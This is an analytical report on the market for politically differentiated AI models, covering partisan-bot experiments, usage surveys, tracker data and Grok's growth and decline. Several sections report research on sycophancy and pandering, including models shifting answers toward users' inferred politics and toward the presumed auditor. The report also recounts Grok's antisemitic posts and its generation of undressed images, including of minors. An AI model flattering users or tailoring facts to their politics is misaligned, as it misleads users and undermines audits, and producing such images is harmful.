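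These scores also help to explain why the choice in He and colleagues' experiment looked so partisan. Going from one's own side's answer to the balanced one cost about 0.06, but going on from there to the opposing side's answer cost another 0.21. A person who must choose between the two extremes compares scores that are 0.27 apart. Once a neutral assistant is available, the relevant gap is less than a quarter of that, and a modest advantage in quality or price might outweigh it. (The pattern is close to the squared cost of distance that d'Aspremont and his co-authors assumed, under which the second half of the journey costs three times as much as the first. An approval scale is only a rough guide to such costs.)

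The line of users from the previous section illustrates the same point. With the left-leaning bot at 0 and the right-leaning bot at 1, users below 1/2 choose the first and users above it choose the second, so everyone ends up with a partisan product. If a neutral bot of equal quality is added at 1/2, a user at position x prefers the left-leaning bot only if x is less than 1/2 - x, that is, below 1/4. The same holds at the other end, so if users are spread evenly, half of them switch to the neutral bot even though their tastes haven't changed. The experiment is therefore consistent with a widespread liking for balanced answers, and the missing neutral option could account for much of the apparent disagreement.

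The studies also differ in what people saw, which may explain some of the difference in their results. Participants in the study by He and colleagues chose a bot by its sources before reading any of its answers, while participants in the other two studies read answers without knowing the source. Someone could choose Fox News as a source out of loyalty and still prefer a balanced answer in a blind test. Real products' answers don't always match their labels. In a Washington Post test that The Decoder describes, half of the answers from Gab's Arya argued only the left-wing side.

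Adding a third bot to He and colleagues' experiment, restricted to news agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press, would show how many people still choose a bot with a partisan label. Some probably would, since He and colleagues cite preliminary work in which Republicans on X tended to pick Grok over the more neutral Perplexity. The choice might also depend on the task. People may be more open to hearing both sides when they ask about the death penalty than when they check whether an event happened, where they may care most about which outlets to believe.

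### Liking to be agreed with

People enjoy agreement in personal matters too. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested its effects on 1,604 people in two studies. In one, participants read about a conflict between people and saw a reply that either affirmed the user's actions or matched what most people thought of those actions. In the other, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either agreeable or not.

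Participants trusted the agreeable model more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to return to it. They also became less willing to repair the relationship. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) likewise found that people preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and that these chatbots made their attitudes more extreme and more confident.

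Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment preferred an assistant that took their side, whichever side that was. A mainstream assistant can do this for every user, so these results don't necessarily favor partisan assistants. The researchers checked that their agreeable model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, which means participants liked roughly what the market already offered.

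A partisan assistant has a harder task than a sycophantic one because its opinions are fixed, while opinions vary among its users. Stray and colleagues found that many people held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions, and that views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the usual left-right division. A conservative who supports unions would sometimes disagree with a consistently conservative assistant, whereas a sycophantic one could agree with him about both unions and immigration.

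### Assistants that adapt to the user's politics

ChatGPT and Grok both seem to shift towards their users' political views. *AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested this by having language models play users with different political outlooks. The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the two assistants without ever stating their ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the assistant moved towards the user's initial view. The assistants also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed more or less confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views, who might otherwise be a partisan assistant's best customers.

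In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) compared more systems and found that they differ a great deal. He used 7,500 conversations with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed this identity in small talk, asked a question about one topic, pressed twice for a direct answer and then asked the assistant to guess the user's ideology. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza.

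Every system went along with the user on pizza, so all of them were able to accommodate. On abortion they behaved differently:

- GPT took a position with every user and mirrored the user's own.
- Grok moved towards conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.
- Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, and it didn't adopt the conservatives' view when it did answer.
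- Gemma, Google's open-weight model, refused everyone.

On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whoever asked. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most, and extended this accommodation to gun control, which the user had not mentioned before. Timoneda also found that the older Grok 3 accommodated liberals on abortion, while the newer Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. A company can thus make its assistant more partisan by having it stop agreeing with one side, even if the assistant's average position barely changes.

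Assistants can also pick up a user's politics from earlier conversations. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered typical Republican or Democratic opinions into ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers varied with the politics ChatGPT had inferred. Its recommendations sometimes included going to church, for example. When it was given no opinions, its answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users.

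This complicates the evidence that mainstream assistants lean left. Standard audits give a model a questionnaire without telling it who is asking, but the model may guess. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) argues that the left-leaning results partly reflect models adapting to the kind of person who would run such a test. When a prompt stated that the user was conservative, the models' answers became less liberal. The political quizzes described earlier, and to some extent the blind ratings above, may therefore exaggerate how left-wing ChatGPT seems to a conservative who has used it for months.

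### Why accommodation hurts a separate partisan product

A user gains from switching to a partisan assistant only if its answers suit them better than the ones they already get. Suppose a conservative's approval would rise by 0.14 on moving from GPT's ordinary answer to a conservative one. If ChatGPT learns their politics and moves its answers halfway toward the conservative one, the remaining gain is 0.07. Differences in price, coding ability or convenience then matter twice as much relative to politics. This is why the niche assistant in the previous section's model lost most of its users when the mainstream assistant moved halfway toward their views.

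In Timoneda's audit, GPT already agreed with conservatives on abortion once they had shown where they stood, and it did the same for liberals. Abortion should be one of the best issues for a conservative assistant to compete on, because it is the issue on which conservatives in Stray and colleagues' experiment lost most from a balanced answer. But an assistant that only agrees with conservatives would offer them what they could get from the mainstream product, and it would perform worse on everything else if its maker has less money to spend.

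Some openings remain for assistants that differ from the mainstream. Claude and Gemma mostly refuse to take a position on abortion, so people who want one have a reason to use another assistant, although ChatGPT is an obvious choice. There is more room on subjects where nearly all mainstream assistants hold firm. For example, Grok is more likely than most to tell a climate sceptic that the science is wrong. Such a product competes by making claims its rivals decline to make, and they may be reluctant to copy it for the same reason they avoid those claims.

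People also cannot see when an assistant is accommodating their views. A conservative who has read that ChatGPT is "woke" may leave without learning that it would have agreed with them, and the experiment by He and colleagues suggests that a brief description is enough to influence which assistant people choose. A partisan brand can therefore attract users even when its answers are no longer distinctive, but it would then depend on its reputation, which a mainstream company could weaken by advertising a conservative setting. Hall has suggested that companies might offer separate models for different political views, since having a choice would make people feel less coerced.

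Assistants probably accommodate users' political views less in everyday use than in the audits, where scripted users disclose their politics and then ask about a contested subject. A person who uses ChatGPT for recipes and tax forms reveals less about their politics, but also has less reason to pay for a political alternative.

### Lasting use and payment

Laboratory experiments also leave out most of what keeps a product in business. He and colleagues paid each participant $4 for about 20 minutes and picked the headlines. Participants who chose a bot used it for all eight headlines. Outside the laboratory, people would first have to want headlines checked, and they could try another assistant after any answer.

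Several of the experiments asked people whether they would use a model again, but it is easy to say yes in a survey, and the answer doesn't show whether someone returns a month later, when the novelty has gone and another app is already open. Grimmer told Fox Business that he and his colleagues think perceived slant affects whether people keep coming back. That is plausible, but their study measured only perceived slant and stated interest.

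Repeated use could strengthen or weaken loyalty. People might discover that a partisan fact-checker makes more mistakes and leave, or they might grow used to its tone and find other assistants irritating. A trial lasting several months, with users free to switch between bots at any time, could show which happens. It would also have to include ordinary work, because all the political experiments here gave every participant contested questions. They measure how people choose when values are at stake, so they provide little evidence about how people choose for everyday tasks.

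The experiments were even further from observing whether people would pay for an assistant that shares their views. The searches in He and colleagues' studies cost about $0.48 per participant. At that rate, someone who checked eight headlines every day would cost the provider about $14.40 a month in search fees, before the cost of the language model or any staff. A conservative who prefers a Fox News bot when both bots are free may value that preference at far less. Researchers could measure this by charging a small fee for the bot each person prefers, or by offering money to use the other one, and raising the amount until people switch.

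## Surveys and usage logs across the whole market

Two surveys of American adults, taken about two weeks apart in early 2026, allow a fairly direct comparison of how many people use each assistant. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger one, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February. Asked "Which of the following artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots do you ever use?", 44% said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.AI.

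The margin of error for the whole sample was 1.6 percentage points, but Pew asked everyone about ChatGPT and only half the sample about each of the other products. Allowing for the half-samples, the margin is about 1.2 points for Grok and 1.1 for Claude. Grok's two-point lead over Claude is therefore only just larger than chance would explain, and rounding could have widened or narrowed it by up to a point.

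From 3 to 6 March, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 adults for the research organisation Epoch AI, asking "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" ChatGPT was used by 31%, Gemini by 21%, Copilot by 11%, Meta AI by 8%, Grok by 5%, Claude by 3%, Perplexity by 2%, and Character.AI and DeepSeek by 1% each. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.2 points, which implies about one point for Grok. One per cent of this sample is about 20 people, too few to say whether Character.AI or DeepSeek had more users.

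ChatGPT had about five and a half times as many American users as Grok in the Pew survey and about six times as many in the Ipsos survey. If the two samples are comparable, around 60% of the people who ever use Grok had used it in the past week, compared with 70% for ChatGPT. This estimate is rough, but it does not suggest that most people tried Grok once and then stopped using it.

Many people use more than one assistant. Only half of the respondents in the Ipsos survey had used any service that week, but the percentages for individual services add up to about 85%, so the average user had used about 1.7 services. Some Grok users probably also used ChatGPT.

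Character.AI's adult users skew young, while Grok's age profile is similar to ChatGPT's. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 7% of adults under 30 use Character.AI, compared with only 1% of those over 50. The survey covers only adults, so it leaves out Character.AI's teenage users. Grok has between 15% and 19% as many users as ChatGPT in every age group.

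Neither list included uncensored models. People who run one at home could have chosen "other" in the Ipsos survey if they thought of it as an AI service. But "other" totaled just 2%, and that also included users of Replika and any other unlisted product who chose it.

### Web visits and app sessions

The tracking firm Similarweb estimates worldwide visits to each assistant's website. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports Similarweb's estimates for September 2026, which were about 5.9 billion visits for ChatGPT, 2.6 billion for Gemini, 1.0 billion for Claude and 356 million for DeepSeek. Grok's 2.3% share comes to roughly 240 million. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* gives Similarweb's estimates for February, the month of the Pew survey.

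The marketing agency Graphite used Similarweb data to count mobile app sessions as well as website visits. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the shares of six assistants from July to September. The table compares these counts with the surveys. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the count did not include the product.

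| Assistant | US adults who ever use it, February | US adults who used it in the past week, March | Web visits worldwide, February | Web visits worldwide, September | Web and app sessions worldwide, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44 | 31 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemini | 24 | 21 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 5 |
| Copilot | 17 | 11 | 1.1 | 1.5 | – |
| Meta AI | 14 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Grok | 8 | 5 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
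| Claude | 6 | 3 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | – | 1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Perplexity | – | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Character.AI | 3 | 1 | – | – | – |

The differentiated assistants have small shares on every measure, but their ranking depends on the measure. DeepSeek barely registers in the Ipsos survey but is ahead of Grok in the worldwide counts for September. The most likely reason is that Ipsos surveyed Americans, while most DeepSeek users live elsewhere. The United States accounts for only 8.8% of the traffic in Graphite's count.

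Surveys also count people, while trackers count visits. Pew would count someone who opens Claude 30 times a day to write software as one user, while Similarweb would count about 900 visits a month if all of them were in a browser. A product with a few heavy users therefore looks more popular in tracker data than in surveys, and one that many people use occasionally looks less popular. Claude and Grok had almost equal shares of web visits in February, although Grok had somewhat more American users. Heavier use by Claude's users could explain this, but so could users outside the United States.

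Website counts can miss much of an assistant's use. Copilot was the third most popular assistant in both surveys but had about 1% of web visits, because people reach it through Windows and Office. Website counts also understate Grok's use, though by less, because they exclude conversations inside X, which a survey respondent could well count as using Grok. They miss use of DeepSeek's open-weight models on other companies' servers, where anyone can run them.

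With apps included, Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* puts the six assistants at 76 billion sessions in September. In the third quarter, 89% of sessions took place on phones and other mobile devices. ChatGPT alone had about 61 billion sessions, roughly ten times its web visits, so its falling share of web visits reflects only a minor part of its use and doesn't prove that users are moving to rivals.

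The app figures also have weaknesses, most clearly for Gemini. Its 5% share of 76 billion is about 3.8 billion sessions, only 1.2 billion more than its web visits. But Infobae cites more than 750 million monthly active users for the Gemini app in late 2025. Unless those users open the app less than twice a month on average, the estimate must miss much of Gemini's use on Android phones. Graphite also left out desktop apps because it lacked reliable data. It sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers, so it has some incentive to report large totals, but no obvious incentive to favor a particular ranking.

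The survey figures are the better guide to how many Americans a differentiated assistant has reached, and the session counts are the better guide to its share of worldwide use. Grok's share is between 2% and 8%, depending on which is used. Both ends of that range are defensible, so a claim about Grok's size is hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure and the month.

### How many users went looking for it

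Ipsos also asked some users in its survey how they had reached the assistant. Several of the survey's usage totals would be smaller if they counted only people who had gone to the assistant's own site or app. Of those who had used Gemini, 47% had seen an AI summary at the top of a Google search, and 39% had gone to Gemini's site or app and typed a question (respondents could give several answers). The share who had gone to the site or app was 42% for Copilot and 21% for Meta AI.

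Applying these percentages to the totals suggests that about 8% of adults went to Gemini itself in the past week, about 5% to Copilot and less than 2% to Meta AI. Ipsos asked Grok's users the same question, with separate answers for Grok's own site, a thread on X, the chat window on X and summaries that Grok had written there. Only 91 people qualified, and Ipsos did not publish results for groups smaller than 100, so the best measure for separating use of Grok as a product from its use as a feature of X is missing.

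Meta AI is a rough comparison for Grok, because it also comes with a social network but nobody markets it as a political alternative. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* reports that it grew from 384 million monthly active users in September 2024 to 1.2 billion in March 2026, and attributes all of that growth to Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger. An assistant can evidently attract a very large audience without distinctive values.

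However, the comparison also counts slightly in Grok's favour. Far fewer Americans use X than use Meta's networks, yet Grok had more than half as many American users as Meta AI in both surveys. If bundling alone explained usage and worked equally well on both companies' networks, Grok should have been further behind. Grok's politics may have attracted the extra users, but so could the quality of the model, its image tools, its looser rules on sexual content or the news coverage it attracts.

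Payment would be a stronger sign that people want a product, but few respondents in the Ipsos survey paid for an assistant. Only 4% of adults paid for their own ChatGPT subscription, compared with 3% for Gemini and 1% each for Claude and Grok. If subscriptions from an employer or school are included, 44 respondents had access to a paid version of Claude and 39 to a paid version of Grok.

Even those 39 call for some caution, because 25 respondents reported subscribing to Clarity AI, a service that fewer than 0.5% of respondents had used in the past week. Some may have a work account they never open, while others probably ticked the wrong box or didn't know what they had. If errors alone can produce a couple of dozen subscribers, 39 people are too few to support any conclusion about how willing Grok's users are to pay.

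### What people use assistants for

The earlier worked example was based on the assumption that one request in ten touches on values. The surveys can't be used to check that proportion because they covered what people had ever done, not how often, but they suggest that most demand is for information and practical help. Among chatbot users in the Pew survey, 86% searched for information, and 63% of those with jobs used chatbots for work. Only 27% got news from them. In the Ipsos survey, 80% of AI users had looked something up or asked for recommendations, 59% had written or edited text and 37% had done technical work.

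Getting news is the listed activity for which an assistant's politics should matter most. Nearly three-quarters of chatbot users never get news from chatbots. This limits the audience for a partisan assistant, but only loosely, because a person can argue about immigration with a chatbot without thinking of that as news.

Companionship is rarer still. In the Pew survey, 8% of chatbot users, or 4% of all adults, used chatbots for company, while 20% of users turned to them for emotional support or advice. In the Ipsos survey, 10% of people who had used AI that week, or about 5% of adults, had at some point used it for "friendship or companionship".

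In the Ipsos survey, about five times as many people had sought company from an AI service as had used Character.AI in the past week. The gap is partly due to the questions, since one covered a lifetime and the other seven days, and some of the remaining people must have used other companion apps. Still, in the Pew survey, where both questions were about what people "ever" do, 4% reported companionship and 3% reported using Character.AI, and plenty of people use Character.AI for fiction or jokes. At least some people who want company seem to get it from ChatGPT or another general assistant, despite defaults that are supposed to make such assistants worse at it. That means the market for companionship is larger than companion apps' own user numbers, and they share it with general assistants.

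People's reasons for avoiding chatbots could reveal unmet demand for different values, but Pew offered non-users only five reasons, which didn't include political slant or refusals. Sixty percent named a lack of interest as a major reason, 54% privacy, 45% doubts about accuracy, 29% not knowing how to use chatbots, and 3% fear of being judged by others. A conservative who avoids ChatGPT because he considers it "woke" might have chosen inaccuracy, and there is no way to distinguish him from others who chose it.

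### Grok and Perplexity on X

In the Pew survey, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use a chatbot, counting independents who lean towards either party. These similar rates are no evidence that ChatGPT's politics are driving conservatives away from chatbots. But the parties could still differ sharply in which assistants they use, and Gottfried and colleagues do not break down the use of individual assistants by party.

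Evidence of such a difference comes from X, where users can tag Grok or Perplexity in a reply and get a public answer. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests made to the two bots between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. The requests were mostly about politics, economics and current events, and they made up 7.6% of all requests to the two bots.

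In September 2026, Wack and Warren published a revised version under a new title, *Fact-check?*. It counts 1,555,275 requests and finds the same partisan skew.

Comparing two bots on one platform rules out several alternative explanations that the market-wide figures leave open. Both bots draw on the same population, and a user calls either one by typing its name. Suppose 60% of the people on X who want facts checked are Republicans. If they picked a bot at random, each bot's audience would be 60% Republican. If the two audiences lean in opposite directions, the political make-up of X can't be the reason.

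Still, the partisan skew does not establish that politics won Grok any users. For example, if Grok had no political reputation, 80 of 100 Republicans and 80 of 100 Democrats might pick it over Perplexity because it belongs to the network. If a reputation then raised the Republican figure to 85 and cut the Democratic one to 40, Grok's audience would be 68% Republican and Perplexity's 80% Democratic, which resembles the pattern that Renault and colleagues found. But Grok would have gone from 160 users to 125. We can't tell whether its reputation helped or hurt without knowing how many people would have used a Grok that lacked it.

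Republicans didn't get especially friendly verdicts either. Both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account, and users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other false, so the bots may still differ politically. But if Republicans went to Grok to hear that their side was right, they were often disappointed, which fits the blind ratings in the previous section better than Grok's image.

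Accuracy probably doesn't explain the partisan skew either, because the two bots were similarly accurate and members of both parties had about the same reason to trust either one. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. In the revised version, which used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers, Grok 3 matched the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and they matched one another 59.3% of the time.

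The survey experiment in the same study suggests that partisans react to the assistant's name. Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans, whose beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checkers. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

Grok's reputation affects people separately from its answers, and probably both helps and hurts it commercially. A name that makes an assistant more credible to one party and less to the other is useful to a company that wants a loyal minority, but a handicap for one that needs tens of millions of ordinary users to pay for training a frontier model. Perplexity's name had no comparable effect, even though its audience on X also leaned heavily toward one party. It is therefore more likely that some Democrats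 came to Perplexity to get away from Grok than that anything partisan in Perplexity attracted them.

### How far the X data reach

Most of Grok's popularity as a fact-checker on X may have nothing to do with its politics. According to the news site Indicator, "Is this true?" was the most common message people sent Grok in the six months after it joined conversations on X, with 447,083 such posts. Wack and Warren's 10% sample of similar requests from January and February 2026 contained 47,899 posts, which implies nearly half a million in those two months.

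Grok typically answered within a minute and had little competition for speed on X. The alternative, Community Notes, displays corrections written by volunteers if raters with differing views find them helpful. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts that Wack and Warren examined had a displayed note, and the typical note appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. A user who wanted an answer during an argument would have asked Grok regardless of its politics.

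Wack and Warren had a language model classify the messages in their sample, and it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Typing "@grok is this true?" under an opponent's post can be a way to mock the author publicly. Choosing a bot in public may therefore express political loyalty more than choosing one in private does. For example, a Democrat who would never tag Grok publicly might still use it privately to find a recipe.

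Public requests are also a small part of what Grok does. If 1.67 million fact-checks were 7.6% of the total, the two bots had roughly 20 million exchanges on X in about eight months, or two to three million a month. Grok's own website had 298.5 million visits in February 2026. Partisan sorting is well documented among people who argue about the news on X, but the same split may not hold among those who use Grok's site to write code or make pictures. A survey of Grok users' party affiliation and reasons for choosing it would be more informative than data from another million posts.

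### Claude and the Pentagon

Claude, a mainstream assistant, offers a comparison because Anthropic took a public stand on values just as Claude's use was starting to grow quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Infobae reports that Claude then rose to first place in Apple's US App Store. Its share of web visits grew from 3.3% in February to nearly 8% in the spring, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, and to 9.6% by September.

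People may have rewarded Anthropic for its stand, but the timing also fits other explanations. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had advertised Claude during the Super Bowl as a chatbot without ads, just as ChatGPT began showing them to its free users. Programmers also use Claude heavily, and their numbers could have grown without any dispute. The refusal could easily explain a burst of downloads in the days after it, but a share that rises for seven months is harder to attribute to one news story, since people who came out of sympathy still had to find the product good enough to keep using.

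Even if the refusal did win customers, they would have been choosing a company they approved of rather than an assistant that would say something ChatGPT wouldn't. The dispute was about what Anthropic would let a government do with its technology, and Claude gave ordinary users the same answers before and after it.

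## Grok and smaller assistants sold on their politics

Elon Musk has promoted Grok to the public as an alternative to "woke" assistants, but his rocket company, SpaceX, has described it to investors as an assistant that seeks the truth. SpaceX bought Grok's developer, xAI, in February 2026, filed a prospectus in May and listed its shares in June. In the prospectus, SpaceX defines truth seeking as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence and logic. It expects Grok to give the most objective answers available, partly because Grok can draw on posts from X, which SpaceX also owns.

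A customer could want a conservative assistant, an objective one, or just one that refuses less often. If Grok gives centrist answers, customers looking for a conservative assistant should be disappointed, while those looking for an objective one might be pleased.

### How far Grok's answers differ

The clearest sign of a conservative turn is the shift Brookings found in Grok's answers to the Political Compass, a quiz of 62 statements on subjects from globalisation to abortion. The researchers used the same prompts as David Rozado's 2024 analysis and compared Grok's answers with those he had collected. No other mainstream assistant had moved much. Brookings also cites a New York Times test in which the version of Grok that xAI released in July 2025 answered further to the right than the May version on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

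Pew's quiz, which still placed Grok on the left, has only 16 questions and covers different topics. A company that corrects particular answers may also leave the model's other opinions unchanged. Musk's overnight change to Grok's answer about threats to Western civilization looks like such a correction.

Other tests found Grok even less distinctive. Americans who rated anonymous answers thought Grok's leaned further left than those of most rivals. Grok's fact-checks agreed with those of professionals almost as often as the professionals agreed with one another. That fits the promise of truth better than the promise of conservatism, although Perplexity agreed with them about as often.

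Grok's popularity is weak evidence that people want conservative answers, because the political difference is small and varies from one version to the next. Many of its users also arrived before the July 2025 changes, so those changes can't be what attracted them. Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) gives Similarweb estimates that imply about 6.6 million people a day used Grok's app in April 2025, more than half the number a year later.

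If users came to Grok for its reputation, they were responding to Musk's marketing, and a more ordinary assistant with the same marketing might have attracted them too.

### Usage since January 2025

Estimates from Apptopia, a firm that tracks mobile app use, show the fastest growth. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Grok's share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 12.0% that December and 15.2% in January 2026, when only ChatGPT and Gemini had larger shares.

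The market also grew by 152% over the year, according to an earlier article, Kantrowitz's *New Data* (2026). If that figure refers to daily users, Grok's American app audience grew about 24-fold from a very small base, and ChatGPT's grew by about 65% even though its share fell from 69.1% to 45.3%. One in five chatbot users had at least two of the apps by the end of 2025, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023, so many people probably added Grok without giving up ChatGPT. A differentiated assistant would be expected to gain users this way, as would any free app that people were curious about.

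Similarweb's estimates of visits to Grok's own website are worldwide and run further into 2026. The table shows them as daily averages because months differ in length. The estimates for December and January come from Forbes BiH's *Grok prestigao DeepSeek i postao treći najveći AI chatbot* (2026), February's from The Decoder, and March's and both Aprils' from Aaj News. The September figure is calculated from Grok's 2.3% share of web visits that month.

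| Month | Visits a day to Grok's website |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 6.5 million |
| December 2025 | 8.7 million |
| January 2026 | 10.1 million |
| February 2026 | 10.7 million |
| March 2026 | 10.5 million |
| April 2026 | 9.3 million |
| September 2026 | about 8 million |

Visits to Grok fell by about a quarter between February and September 2026, to below their level in December, but they were still higher than in April 2025.

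Grok's average daily app users also fell in the spring, from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April, and from 1.4 million to 1.1 million in the United States. Grok ranked second in the world on this measure in January but had dropped to fifth by April, behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Claude gained seven million daily app users in April, so even if everyone who left Grok had gone to Claude, they would account for only about a quarter of its growth.

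Graphite's count of sessions across six assistants is the most recent to include apps. Together, the six had 37% more sessions in September than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), so Grok's website was losing visitors while the market was still growing.

Why it lost them is unclear. Aaj News mentions product changes, limits on subscriptions and internal problems at xAI. About half of the company's co-founders had left by February. Forbes BiH cites a Financial Times report that one of them left after tension over demands to improve the models. Problems like these could hurt any assistant, whatever its politics.

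### Why Apptopia and Similarweb disagree

Grok had 15.2% of U.S. users of AI assistant mobile apps in January 2026, according to Apptopia, and 3.4% of worldwide visits to AI assistant websites in February, according to Similarweb. Neither figure includes conversations with Grok inside X.

Similarweb estimated that in April ChatGPT had 244.9 million daily app users and Grok had 12.2 million, a ratio of 20 to 1. The ratio for daily web visits was also about 20 to 1, so the difference between apps and websites explains very little. The app figures count people and the web figures count visits, so that distinction doesn't seem to matter much either.

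The remaining possible explanations are geography and method. Similarweb's own figures don't suggest that Grok is much more popular in the United States than elsewhere, because Americans made up only about a tenth of Grok's daily app users.

The two firms must also disagree about how many Americans use these apps, because combining their estimates gives an implausibly low figure for ChatGPT. In Apptopia's data, ChatGPT had three times Grok's share of American users. If Grok had 1.4 million daily app users in the United States, as Similarweb estimated for March, ChatGPT would have had only about 4.2 million. Yet in the Ipsos survey that month, 31% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, which is roughly 80 million people. Some of them use it only on a computer and others open it once a week, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

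Ipsos found about six weekly ChatGPT users for every Grok user, a ratio between the two trackers' estimates. The survey also counted people who use Grok on X, which should have favoured Grok, so Apptopia's ratio of three to one probably overstates Grok's use relative to ChatGPT's. One possible reason is that Apptopia's sample includes too many men, which would inflate its figure for Grok because it estimates that 82% of Grok's weekly users are male.

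Both series are more useful for their direction than for their level. Both show that Grok grew a lot up to January 2026, and Similarweb's later figures show the decline. Neither counts business software that uses Grok through xAI's programming interface, as Nolan points out in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026). Nolan also quotes Apptopia's Tom Grant, who thinks the market could come to resemble video streaming, with a few large services and several smaller ones that survive by being different. Grok's growth in 2025 would fit that forecast, but it doesn't show which of Grok's differences from other assistants mattered.

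### The events of July 2025 and January 2026

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, including praise for Hitler. xAI deleted the posts and later apologised. It released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July and added animated companion characters on 14 July. The rightward shift that the New York Times measured dates from the same month. The effects of these events on user numbers would be hard to separate even with daily data, and the Apptopia shares that Kantrowitz gives for 2025 are eleven months apart.

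Forbes BiH describes January 2026 as the fourth month in a row in which visits to Grok's website rose, which implies that they did not rise in September 2025. The run of growth that took the website to its peak therefore started after any lift Grok got in July from the new model, the companions or the publicity.

Grok evidently kept growing in the six months after the antisemitic posts. It might have grown faster without them, and usage data would not show potential customers it lost, such as an employer that considered Grok for its staff but chose another assistant.

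Grok's companions are a more plausible attraction than its politics because they set it apart more clearly. Kantrowitz writes that one anime-style companion will take part in sexual fantasies with some prodding, and he connects such features to Grok's mostly male audience. The Washington Post reported that xAI employees reviewed users' sexual conversations with Grok and worked to train it on them. This is good evidence that xAI expected the feature to make money, but it doesn't show whether the feature did.

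Grok's mostly male audience might reflect the work people do with it as much as its companions, since an app popular with programmers could easily attract mostly men. Claude has no flirtatious characters, yet 77.8% of its weekly users were male in the same data, compared with about half of ChatGPT's users and 45% of Gemini's.

In early January 2026, news broke that Grok would produce undressed images of people, including minors, on request. Daily downloads of the app rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, and its share of American app users rose from 12.0% to 15.2%.

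Still, the scandal can explain only a small part of Grok's rise. Grok had already reached 12.0% in December. Even if the whole January increase came from people who wanted such images or had read about them, it accounts for only 3.2 of the 13.6 percentage points Grok gained over the year. The web figures are weaker evidence that the scandal had any effect. Visits to Grok's site rose by about 16% from December to January, but visits to Gemini rose by more than 19% without a comparable scandal.

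That January, 53.8% of visitors to Grok's site were new, the highest share of any major chatbot. Curiosity could explain the high share, and daily visits could have fallen below their December level by September because the newcomers soon lost interest. But they could also have left because Claude and Gemini improved, so the decline doesn't show why they came.

If some users came to Grok for the companions or the images, they were still responding to what it permits, which this report counts as value differentiation, but their choice would have little to do with the conservative politics for which Grok is known. This advantage is also hard to keep. The images led to regulatory investigations in Europe, so xAI also faced the legal risk that might keep larger companies out of this niche.

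### Subscribers and income in the prospectus

SpaceX's prospectus has the best available figures on how many people use and pay for Grok. In March 2026, X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly active users, of whom 117 million used Grok's features. That 21% share could be due entirely to Grok being bundled with X.

Similarweb's estimates suggest that much of this use was occasional or took place on X. Grok's app and website together had about 24 million daily users and visits that month, at most about a fifth of the 117 million, since some people may have used both.

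Social Media Today reports about 6.3 million paying subscribers. Of these, 1.9 million paid for a SuperGrok plan, a subscription to Grok itself, and 4.4 million paid for X Premium or Premium+, which combine social network features with fuller access to Grok.

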